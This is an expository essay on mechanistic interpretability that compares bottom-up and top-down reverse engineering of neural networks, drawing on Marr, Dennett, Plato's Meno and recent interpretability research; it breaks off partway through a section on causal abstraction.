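# Reverse engineering a neural network from its parts upward or from its task downward

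## What it means to reverse engineer a mind from its parts or from its task

Reverse engineering means finding out how an existing system works without having its plans. Companies do it to their rivals' products, and neuroscientists and psychologists do something similar with the brain. Researchers also do it to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, in a field now called mechanistic interpretability. Although people build these networks, they still need to reverse engineer them because developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

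Researchers can reverse engineer a neural network from the bottom up or from the top down. In the bottom-up approach, they start with the units and the connections between them and work up to an account of what the whole network does. In the top-down approach, they start with a task, a behaviour or a theory of the mind and look inside the network for whatever implements it. The two approaches require different prior knowledge, so researchers can hope to find different things with each.

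### One calculator, three descriptions

When someone types 89 + 12 into a pocket calculator, it displays 101. An engineer who opens the case can describe which transistors conduct, which block, and how the pattern changes after each key press. A shopkeeper can describe the calculator as a device that adds. Both descriptions are correct, and a person could fully understand either one without knowing the other.

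David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, developed a method from cases like this. In *Vision* (1982), he asked three questions about a supermarket cash register. Researchers now call these questions Marr's levels.

The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, and addition has the same properties whether numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. Marr argued that the register adds prices instead of multiplying them because shoppers' sense of a fair bill requires it. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, nor should paying for them in two piles, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Marr held it to be a theorem that these rules define addition, which is slightly too strong. Cubing each price, adding the cubes and taking the cube root also satisfies all four rules, but gives a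 bill of about £1.26 for two £1 loaves. Excluding this method takes a further rule, for instance that two identical items cost twice as much as one. The error doesn't undermine Marr's scheme, but it shows that a description of a task can seem complete and still fit more than one function.

The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents the numbers and what steps it takes. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates Marr's levels with the sum above. A device could add 9 and 2, write 1 and carry 1, as schoolchildren do. It could also convert to binary and add 1011001 and 0001100 to get 1100101, and its keys and display would look the same. Marr noted that pocket calculators mostly worked directly in base 10, while general-purpose computers converted to base 2.

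Neural networks can also perform the same task in different ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six networks by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, while the other two count and look for duplicates. The researchers generated 600 variants of these networks, all at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone could not distinguish the variants that sort from those that count.

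The implementation level concerns the physical form. A child using a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a cash register full of wires. Marr also gave the example of a machine, built from the children's wooden construction set Tinkertoys, that played unbeatable noughts and crosses. In a working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) had counted four levels rather than three, with the extra one between the algorithm and the hardware.

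Marr admitted that algorithms and mechanisms are easier to reach by experiment. He still put the task first, because he thought the nature of a computation depends more on the problem than on the hardware that solves it. In the book's closing conversation, he complained that colleagues were so entranced by mechanisms that they mistook them for understanding. Studying only neurons to understand perception, he wrote, is like studying only feathers to understand flight, because the structure of feathers makes sense only after one understands aerodynamics. He gave a more exact example from the eye. A physiologist who traces the wiring of retinal cells can learn how they respond, but explaining why each cell responds to a round patch of the visual field, with regions that excite it and regions that inhibit it, takes the mathematics of filtering images.

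This is an argument about the order of work, and knowing the task is not enough to identify the algorithm a system uses. Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio faced this problem in their own theory of how two eyes produce depth perception. Experiments on human viewers ruled out their first algorithm and favoured a second, but their computational theory did not change. Zednik, in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, finds the same problem across brain science, where top-down researchers produce hypotheses about algorithms fairly easily but struggle to learn which are true.

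### Dennett and the assumption of good design

In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) treated Marr's method as one kind of reverse engineering, which he defined as interpreting an existing artefact by working out the design considerations behind it. If Raytheon wanted to compete with a General Electric device, its engineers would buy several, run them, x-ray them and take them apart. They would ask why each part was there, such as why General Electric made certain wires so heavy and what the extra memory registers were for.

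The procedure assumes that such questions have answers. Dennett held that "optimality must be the default assumption", because an analyst who cannot suppose a good reason for a feature cannot begin. He held this even though he knew that engineers leave useless parts in their designs and overlook obvious short cuts. He also expected separate teams with the same tightly specified problem to reach similar designs, as five teams would if asked for a wooden bridge across a particular gorge. If that held for minds, a good analysis of the task would reveal much about the mechanism.

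It holds less well for anything that evolved. Dennett reported an objection to Marr from the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and others that natural selection sets no goals in advance, so there may be no neat specification to recover, and no guarantee that the brain meets it optimally. Dennett added that human engineers isolate subsystems and give each a single job because they fear side effects they cannot foresee. Evolution has no foresight, so it does not isolate parts in this way. Most of the resulting interactions are harmful, but a few are useful, and organisms end up with parts that serve several functions at once. An analyst who looks for a single function in such a part will find an incomplete answer at best. The same caution applies to artificial networks, because ordinary training does not isolate their parts either.

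Dennett's remedy was to supplement Marr's approach with what he called bottom-up reverse engineering. He meant Artificial Life, a movement whose members specify many small elements, let them interact, and try to describe what the whole group does. He counted neural network models as one branch of it. He used "bottom-up" to mean building a system from its parts rather than taking one apart.

### What "top-down" and "bottom-up" can mean

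Rauss and Pourtois (2013) observe in *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* that psychologists and neuroscientists constantly use the terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" but seldom define them. Dennett had already addressed one source of confusion, which is that the terms sometimes describe influences inside the system under study rather than ways of studying it. When a person listens to speech, for example, the sound works bottom-up and the listener's expectations work top-down. Dennett described a speech-recognition program, attached to a chess game for a demonstration to Pentagon officials, that interpreted a general's throat-clearing as "Pawn to King-4". The program relied too much on top-down influences, but that doesn't determine how anyone should study it.

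Even as names for research methods, "bottom-up" and "top-down" have several meanings. The plainest refers to where the research starts. In *Re: Forward vs. Reverse Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1996) called working from the brain up to the mind bottom-up, and working from the mind down to the brain top-down. He also gave a second pair of meanings, in which the bottom is sensing and moving and the top is "higher" thought. Harnad counted both directions as reverse engineering and compared them to crews boring a tunnel from two sides of a mountain with no assurance of meeting. Zednik, however, treats "reverse-engineering" as another name for the top-down strategy.

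People also use the terms to distinguish data-driven research from hypothesis-driven research. Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, has described bottom-up work as study "without a priori theories". Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, reply that bottom-up work carries assumptions too, because researchers must choose which components to record and at what scale, what to disturb, and which behaviours to count as a response. They add that writing these assumptions down lets researchers test them instead of letting them shape the results unnoticed.

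Finally, the terms can refer to the level of the finished explanation, so that an account based on cells is bottom-up and one based on goals or beliefs is top-down. A single study of the calculator can be classified differently under each meaning. An engineer might begin with the transistors, suspect from the start that some of them handle the carry, and finish with a statement about the algorithm. That study is bottom-up in its starting point and top-down in its reliance on a hypothesis, and its conclusion is at Marr's middle level. The starting point is the easiest of the three to establish for a given study, and the names of the two routes refer only to it.

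### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units with weighted links between them, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function g:

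a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The output a is the neuron's activation, a term also used for the vector of outputs that a group of neurons produces on a given input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A learning algorithm, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the network produces suitable outputs for its inputs. The largest networks have trillions of weights.

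Most large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and is trained to predict the next one. For each token it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens' vectors, and the layers between them consist of neurons like the one above. Because all these parts write to the same vector, an early layer can affect a much later one without a dedicated wire between them, so a transformer's wiring diagram is less informative than a calculator's.

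Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that they take to stand for one concept each. A direction combines neurons in fixed proportions, and a network may have more useful directions than neurons.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one piece of the computation. Researchers have often studied how models complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Sun and Toneva write that earlier researchers found the same circuit for this task in two sizes of the model GPT-2, and a different one throughout the Pythia family of models.

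Researchers have several standard tools for studying a network's internal workings. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen variable, such as the grammatical category of a word, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Ablation means switching off a part to see what changes, and neuroscientists call the same operation a lesion. In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from a different input, then checks whether the output changes as it should if that state encodes the chosen variable.

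The sparse autoencoder goes after features without a list of concepts to look for. It is a second model, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction and each f is its strength. Training favours an accurate copy and penalises the use of many entries, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input. A person or another model then labels each entry by inspecting the inputs on which it is strong. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, and say it was first applied to models with billions of weights in mid-2024.

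### Why a list of labelled parts falls short

A system's organisation is the set of roles its parts play and how those roles depend on one another. Labelling the parts is not enough to describe it, as a very small network shows. Suppose the network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two neurons. The first neuron has activation 1 when at least one input is 1, and the second has activation 1 when both are. In network A, the single output is the first activation minus the second, and in network B, it is the sum of the two.

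| Inputs | "At least one" neuron | "Both" neuron | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Network A detects whether its two inputs differ, and network B counts how many are on. Their neurons have the same activations on every input, so they get the same labels, and a probe would read the same variables from both networks equally well. Ablating the "both" neuron changes either network's output only when both inputs are on, so a researcher who recorded only that this neuron matters would still describe the two networks identically. The networks differ in the sign of one weight, which makes the "both" neuron cancel the other neuron's contribution in A and add to it in B.

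Vilas and colleagues adopt the classic philosophical sense of mechanistic explanation, which covers the relevant entities, what each of them does, and how they are arranged in space and time to produce the phenomenon. They find that many interpretability studies locate a component with a causal effect and treat the location as the explanation. They cite a case where this misled people. Researchers had located layers of a GPT model that carry factual information, but later work found that intervening on those layers did not edit the facts as expected. A wiring diagram is also not enough if it doesn't show what each part does. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

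### How interpretability researchers sort their own methods

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes bottom-up from top-down interpretability, a contrast that later papers often repeat. The paper classes mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up because it explains a network through neurons and circuits, and classes its own method as top-down because it studies representations, meaning patterns of activity across populations of neurons. It models this contrast on a division in neuroscience between a "Sherringtonian" view, on which cognition results from connections between cells, and a "Hopfieldian" view, on which it results from the activity of populations.

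Representation engineering begins with a concept or function that the researcher names, such as honesty. The researcher writes prompts that should bring it out, records the activations, and fits a linear model that yields a direction, which Zou and colleagues call a reading vector. The researcher can then monitor the network's activations along that direction or push them that way. Zou and colleagues used this method to increase honesty, which raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. The gain is good evidence that the intervention affects answers, but it leaves open how the network computes honesty, or whether it does.

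Their case for working at this level rests partly on an analogy. Someone could in principle derive psychology from neurotransmitters, or read a program in assembly code, but would seldom gain by it. They also argue that circuits probably cannot fully explain networks even in principle, and cite image-recognition networks that keep working after researchers remove entire layers. The analogy is a good argument that working at this level is more convenient. The evidence from missing layers is weaker, since it shows that the computation has backups or proceeds by gradual refinement. A circuit-level account would have to include those, which would make it longer and harder to find, but not impossible.

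Zou et al. contrast the two approaches in a table that associates "bottom-up" with composition, small chunks, neurobiology, mechanistic explanation and the microscopic, and "top-down" with decomposition, big chunks, psychology, functional explanation and the macroscopic. This sorting conflates the direction of work, the size of the parts and the kind of explanation. Vilas et al. keep these separate. They treat neurons, circuits and population activity as finer or coarser descriptions of the implementation, so choosing a coarser description does not move an analysis up Marr's levels. Consistent with this, a diagram by Zou et al. places both approaches at the algorithmic and implementational levels and omits the computational level, where Marr wanted to start. He et al. find that interpretability research generally neglects the computational level.

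Researchers also classify individual methods differently. *UniCog* (2026), a study of cognitive abilities in language models, classifies probing as top-down. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability but now often counts as a mechanistic method, which would make it bottom-up under Zou and colleagues' scheme. Causal tracing disturbs internal states to find which ones an output depends on. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, list it as bottom-up, along with circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders. However, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in a GPT model, and Vilas and colleagues cite that study as an example of top-down work.

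Sun and Toneva distinguish two approaches within circuit research. In the top-down approach, researchers propose an algorithm and then try to align it with the network. In the bottom-up approach, they isolate a circuit and then interpret it. Proposing candidate algorithms is largely guesswork, and for a complex task there may be no plausible candidate at all. Even a good alignment does not guarantee that the network runs the algorithm. Isolating a circuit can be framed as a precise optimisation problem, but working out what the circuit does takes a great deal of manual effort.

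Most studies work both upward from a network's parts and downward from its task. Shou and Guan take from psychology the claim that jealousy of a rival depends on the rival's superiority and on how much the field of competition matters to one's self-image. They extract a direction for each factor, along with one for the day of the week as a control that should make no difference, and then steer the models along these directions to see whether their judgements of jealousy change. The study starts with a hypothesis about the task but derives the directions from data, and its title calls the result mechanistic. Circuit research also combines the two approaches, because researchers have to choose a task, such as completing "John gave the drink to", and decide what counts as a correct answer before they can find the circuit that does it. The survey by Barez and colleagues instead sorts research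 by goals and assumptions into six orientations, including a pragmatic one that aims at useful safety interventions and an ambitious one that aims at complete understanding.

In a purely bottom-up study, a researcher would have to recognise the network's organisation without bringing any task, concept or expected role to it. Philosophers have doubted since antiquity that anyone can find a thing without first knowing what it is.

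## The argument that you cannot find what you have not defined

This doubt goes back to Plato's dialogue *Meno* (translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924), in which Socrates and Meno try to define virtue. Meno suggests that virtue is the ability to procure good things justly. Socrates objects that justice is a part of virtue, so Meno is using a part to define the whole. He asks whether anyone can know a part of virtue without knowing virtue itself, and Meno says no.

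Meno has run out of definitions and asks Socrates three questions. How will Socrates look for something when he has no idea what it is? Which of the things he does not know will he choose to look for? If he came upon it by luck, how would he know he had found it? Socrates restates the questions as the dilemma that people cannot inquire either into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for.

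Socrates rejects this conclusion. He proposes that the soul is immortal and learned everything before birth, so what people call learning is recollection. To support this, he questions a slave who has never studied geometry, and the slave works out how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. Haslanger, in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, a handout for an MIT philosophy course, asks whether recollection only pushes the problem back, since the soul must have learned these things somehow in an earlier life. The slave may instead have gained the knowledge during the questioning, by reasoning from what he already believed.

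Scholars disagree about how ignorant Meno's searcher is meant to be. Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, holds that for Plato you must know what a thing is to know its other features, but not to inquire into it. Fine emphasises Plato's distinction between knowledge and true belief, and on this reading someone with a few true beliefs about virtue can start looking. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, replies that Meno has plenty of beliefs about virtue and still has a problem. He lacks a definition that explains why all the virtues are virtues, and Socrates has ruled out knowing virtue's parts or qualities before knowing what virtue is, so Meno has no clues to go by. People who have lost their keys will recognise them because they know what keys are, but a person looking for a definition doesn't yet have the knowledge needed to recognise it.

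The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi revived the dilemma in the twentieth century to argue that scientists must rely on knowledge they cannot put into words. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, answered that one can escape it without such knowledge. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, agreed in a note on the exchange, *Discussion* (Simon, 1977), which rejects Polanyi's premise that people who know what they are looking for have no problem left. For example, someone asked for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 can check an answer by multiplying, but still has to find 83 and 97. This distinction between having a test and having the answer resolves one half of the dilemma. It does not resolve the other half, because a searcher with no test at all would not recognise the answer.

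### From virtue to mechanisms

Applied to reverse engineering, the surviving half becomes a short argument about any property or part X that an investigator hopes to find:

1. To find X in a mechanism, an investigator needs a criterion for X, meaning a test of whether a given part or arrangement of parts is X.
2. A description of the parts and their connections does not supply that criterion.
3. An investigator who has only that description therefore cannot recognise X in it.

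The argument is valid, and its second premise can be true even if the parts determine whether X is there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that low-level facts entirely define a neural network, and that researchers know all of these facts but still do not understand the network. Researchers can have a description complete enough to determine the answer to a question and still not know which question to ask.

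Suppose someone asks whether a network has a goal. Two very small networks each steer a cart along a warehouse aisle with a charging dock at the 7-metre mark. The cart's position is x. The cart moves forwards when the network's output is positive, moves backwards when the output is negative, and stops when the output is zero.

Network P: output = d − x

Network Q: output = 7 − x

In P, d is the activation of a neuron that encodes where the dock appears in a camera's view. In Q, the 7 is a constant set by training. Both carts drive to the dock from any starting point.

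If having a goal means reaching the same end state from many starting points, both networks have one. Another investigator may also require the network to represent its destination. For that, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations carry information about the thing, the network uses this information, and an intervention can make the network misrepresent the thing. P's neuron meets all three. Moving the dock to 4 metres changes d, and the cart follows. Setting d to 4 without moving the dock makes the cart stop in the wrong place. Q's constant fails the first condition because it is 7 wherever the dock stands. A stricter investigator might deny that even P has a goal, because it only compares two numbers, as a thermostat does, and never compares plans.

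These three investigators could agree about every weight in both networks and still disagree about which network has a goal. Looking more closely at the weights would not help, because they disagree about what "goal" means. Once they choose a definition, they can answer the question with a few experiments.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) raise the same issue about deception. Before researchers look for deception inside a model, they need to say what lying and deceiving are, and whether the model has the mental states these require. Researchers can also take a definition from an existing theory, as some did when they looked for a "global workspace" inside a language model.

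### The cathedral and its stones

Bill Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, made this point to interpretability researchers with a comparison to buildings. On the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt had described mechanistic interpretability as matching low-level components to pieces of a human-understandable algorithm, then working upward. In a reply he reposted as *Mechanistic interpretability is necessary, but not sufficient, for understanding how LLMs work* (2023), Benzon agreed that researchers must identify the components but questioned the "working upward". Someone could catalogue a pile of all the stone blocks, beams, hinges, coloured glass and roof tiles from a Gothic cathedral and have no idea that the building had flying buttresses, the arched props outside its walls. Benzon added an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which an odd metal contraption in an antique shop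 makes sense once the shopkeeper explains that it is an olive pitter.

Benzon used the cathedral comparison again in *Why Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Phenomenology* (2026), quoting a text by the chatbot Claude. The text presents the buttresses as the solution to a design problem, how to build tall walls with large windows. The added detail makes the comparison easier to test, though Claude's authorship gives it no extra authority.

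The comparison is unfair to interpretability in one respect. An inventory of loose stones omits where each stone goes, whereas researchers have a network's complete wiring. An engineer with a survey of every stone in its place could calculate the forces, find that the vault pushes the walls outwards, and show that they would give way without the buttresses. The engineer would need to know mechanics and ask what keeps the building up, but could do this without knowing what the bishop wanted. The survey could not explain why anyone wanted so much coloured light, because the reason has to do with worship. Similarly, researchers can use a network's wiring to work out what a part contributes to a behaviour they have chosen to study, but to explain why the network acquired that behaviour, they also have to look at its training.

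### Concepts that people lack

Starting from the task provides a criterion but creates the opposite problem, because investigators find only what they already have a concept for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for researchers who list concepts and look for matching parts, since the network may not use those concepts.

Sharkey and colleagues give several reasons to expect a mismatch between the features people would look for and those a model uses. Some image-recognition models identify elephants by the texture of their skin more than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who searched such a model only for trunks and fins would miss much of what it relies on. Other models predict protein structures from sequences, which people cannot do, so there may be no human method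 to look for.

Their clearest example is modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do it. The network converted each number into sines and cosines at several frequencies, then combined them using identities such as this one, where w sets the frequency:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

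Waves suit the task because they repeat, as the hours on a clock do. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and anyone looking for the steps of school arithmetic would not have found them, because the network did not use them.

This is good evidence that a list of concepts drawn up in advance can be too short, but weaker evidence that networks use concepts people lack. Mathematicians have described functions as sums of waves for two centuries, and the researchers could recognise the method because they already knew it.

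Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network uses but people could not grasp even with effort and a good explanation. If a network relies heavily on such concepts, the bottom-up route fails too, because its results must also make sense to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that networks use few or no alien concepts the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They regard it as a precondition for mechanistic interpretability, but they present it as a conjecture and do not argue that it is true.

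The bottom-up route has its own assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, for example, treat features as directions and assume that only a few are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that some versions also assume a feature is seldom both weak and important. The training text matters too. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a model's general training text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chats had one. The bottom-up route can still find concepts that nobody listed, but only in a form the method allows.

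### Searching with less than a definition

The first premise of the numbered argument requires a criterion, which can be much less than a definition. In the *Meno*, the original square has sides of two feet, so a square with double the area must measure eight square feet. The slave tries sides of four feet (sixteen square feet) and then three feet (nine square feet) before he settles on the diagonal of the original square. He could not have said in advance which line he needed, but he could calculate an area and reject a wrong answer.

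Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a similar cycle. Researchers break a network into parts, propose a role for each, test the proposals, and revise the parts or the roles when a proposal fails. They add that even confused concepts can be useful along the way. The field has no satisfactory formal definition of "feature", for example, but has made progress anyway.

This works only if something stays fixed while the rest changes. The slave revised his guesses, but his target stayed at eight square feet. A researcher who changes both the definition of a goal and the choice of neurons after every failed test will eventually find a goal in almost any network.

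An investigator can also identify a target by its effects before understanding it. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he predicted. Interpretability researchers use the same strategy when they look for whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests by switching off parts until it stops refusing. Williams and colleagues defend this use of behaviour on the grounds that understanding a part's role means finding out what it contributes to some larger activity.

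The risk is that the effect has no single cause of the expected kind. Le Verrier later attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, called Vulcan, but no such planet exists, and physicists now explain the oddity with Einstein's theory of gravity. A model's refusals might likewise result from many small influences rather than from a mechanism for refusing.

Some discoveries began without even a target of this kind. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex while projecting spots onto a screen. The spots had little effect, but the cell fired rapidly when the edge of a glass slide cast a faint line across the screen at a particular angle. Hubel and Wiesel had found cells that respond to lines of one orientation, which they had neither defined nor been looking for.

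This is a strong case for the bottom-up route, though Hubel and Wiesel did have a criterion. They treated a burst of firing as a response and, because the cell was in a visual area, they looked for its cause in what the cat saw. At that moment they recognised one cell's preferred stimulus. They later found that cells with the same preference lie in columns, and proposed that cells with simple responses feed those with more complex ones. To get from the surprising response of one cell to an account of how the cells are organised, they needed hypotheses about how the cells combine.

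Finally, researchers can use successful prediction as the criterion. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Under this definition, researchers can start without first settling what a goal or a concept is. Prediction alone is not quite enough, because an exact copy of a network predicts its behaviour perfectly but explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore connect understanding with compression. A good explanation is much shorter than the observations it accounts for, and people can follow it, unlike a compressed computer file.

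Even a short and accurate explanation may not answer the original question. The formula 7 − x predicts everything that network Q does, but the three investigators would still disagree about whether Q has a goal. Williams and colleagues accept that a network may therefore have no single correct division into parts. For them, "finding the organisation" means finding a division that serves a stated purpose, and they would judge it by how well it helps researchers explain, predict or control the network for that purpose. Someone who wants to detect deception may then divide the same network differently from someone who wants to know how it generalises.

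None of these replies refutes the numbered argument, because in every case the investigator uses something that is not in the description of the parts. But the replies do show that this addition can be very small, sometimes only a way of telling when a cell has responded.

### Porcelain and the IBM System/360

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) object to the whole idea of reverse engineering a mind. They argue that cognitive scientists confuse two different tasks that the term covers. The idea came to Guest during a television quiz, when a panellist heard that China had imported the tips for its ballpoint pens until 2017 and wondered how anyone could reverse engineer an iPhone but not a pen.

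Their example of copying a substance is porcelain. Chinese potters had perfected it by the fourteenth century, and Europeans tried to copy it with glass, soapstone and animal bones. Potters in Florence made a soft version in about 1575, and the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. Soon afterwards a Jesuit missionary, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, sent home detailed accounts of the Chinese method.

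Guest and colleagues define the task formally. Given a set of possible ingredients I, a class of methods M and a list of target properties T, find some of the ingredients, I′, and a method m such that

m(I′) = S, where S ≈ T

The product S must have every relevant property of the original. Even 50 possible ingredients allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, so the search is vast. Guest and colleagues give a figure more than 100,000 times too high, but the error does not affect their point.

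For copying a computer, they use the IBM System/360, a family of mainframes that went on sale in 1965. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to run the software written for it, and by 1971 they had produced the first of their own compatible machines, the ES EVM series. The formal task is to build a computer c that is functionally equivalent to a target t. Every program P that runs on t must also run on c, and for every input i to P,

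c(P, i) = t(P, i)

This definition does not require the machines' internal designs to match, and they did not. One model in the series, the ES-1040, combined ways of queuing instructions and organising memory that no single IBM model used together.

| | Porcelain | System/360 |
|---|---|---|
| What the copy must share | Material properties | Results of running programs |
| Possible solutions | Very few | Unlimited |
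| Evidence of success | Matching measurements | Programs run correctly |
| Time taken | Centuries | Less than ten years |
| Outside help | Espionage | Espionage, licences and published principles |

Evidence that helps someone copy porcelain can mislead someone copying a computer. Each property that a porcelain sample shares with the original makes it more likely that the two materials are the same, and a sample that is slightly too opaque may need only a small change of recipe. But two identical laptops can have different contents in memory, and a laptop and a single-board computer can play the same video despite their different hardware. When a cloned computer fails to run a program, it may be unclear what to change. Guest and colleagues also cite a theorem that no procedure can decide in general whether two computers are equivalent. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited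 memory. Real computers are hard to compare because there are too many cases to check.

Guest and colleagues accuse cognitive scientists of calling the mind a computer but testing their models in ways that don't fit that claim. One of their examples is a 2021 paper by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, which supports the use of artificial networks as models of vision partly on the grounds that they predict how cells in the brain's visual areas respond. Guest and colleagues consider such correlations irrelevant if the brain is a computer, because a system with different internal states could compute the same function.

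Recordings can help test which algorithm a brain or network uses, even though a correlation between the two cannot establish that they use the same one. Some proposed algorithms imply that certain images will produce similar internal states, and recordings that show otherwise are evidence against those algorithms.

Guest and colleagues think neither kind of reverse engineering suits something that nobody engineered. Both copying projects drew on information from the people who made the original. The Soviet engineers and their partners had documents about the System/360 and knew how engineers generally design computers, and d'Entrecolles could report what the potters did. Nobody designed the brain, so there are no plans to obtain. Guest and colleagues want cognitive scientists to do ordinary science instead, by analysing a capacity, stating a theory of it and building a model of that theory.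 They acknowledge that some scholars, including van Rooij in 2008, have used "reverse engineering" only as a metaphor, and they ask for more care with it.

The argument is about minds and brains, and it applies only partly to artificial networks. Nobody designed a trained network's algorithm either, but developers know its architecture, training data and training objective, and they can read every weight. No neuroscientist has comparable information about a brain.

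### One function, many mechanisms

Much of this objection rests on multiple realisability, the thesis that different physical structures can perform the same function. The ES-1040 and the IBM machines are one example, and the calculators that add in base 10 or in binary are another. Guest and colleagues quote the philosopher Mary Litch, who holds that a computational state is multiply realisable in two ways. Many kinds of object can be in that state, and slightly different physical conditions within one object can count as the same state, just as a range of voltages may count as a 1.

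The difficulty arises mainly in working from function to mechanism, because different mechanisms can compute the same function. Guest and colleagues therefore reject the claim, made by Nick Chater and other cognitive scientists, that reverse engineering a computational system moves mainly in that direction. Investigators can still work upward from a mechanism, since a complete mechanism with specified inputs and outputs determines the function it computes, but they need a criterion for recognising what it does.

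Defenders of reverse engineering can reply that they want to know how one particular system works, not to choose among all the mechanisms that could perform its function. The builders of the ES EVM, by contrast, needed only matching results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this reply precise by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Two algorithms that always give the same outputs can therefore differ in explanatory faithfulness. Researchers can test for explanatory faithfulness in an artificial network because they can record and alter any activation exactly.

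Behaviour can also narrow the possibilities when researchers look beyond correct answers. Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases, patterns of breakdown and other signatures of particular algorithms. The two calculators that agree on 89 + 12 may disagree on 0.1 + 0.2. A machine that works in base 10 can store both numbers exactly and return 0.3, while one that uses standard binary arithmetic has to round them and returns 0.30000000000000004 at full precision. An investigator could use that error to tell the machines apart without opening either.

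At least for artificial networks, these replies answer the claim that multiple realisability makes reverse engineering hopeless. However, reverse engineering is not guaranteed to produce a unique explanation, since researchers have proved that several explanations can fit the same network equally well, even when the evidence includes its internal states.

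## What can be proved about recovering an algorithm from a network

Proving that several explanations fit the same network requires a precise definition of "fit". The usual one is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match its variables to internal states of the network so that changing a matched state affects the output as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm may leave out most of the network's detail.

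*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this framework to describe many of the field's methods in common terms, including circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and activation steering. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers working with large language models in practice aim for an approximate version with looser requirements for a match.

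### Swapping a state in a network that adds

Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the method with a network of this kind. A researcher suspects that the network adds a and b first, so that one internal state holds a + b. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7). They then run the base input again, but replace the suspected state with its value from the source run.

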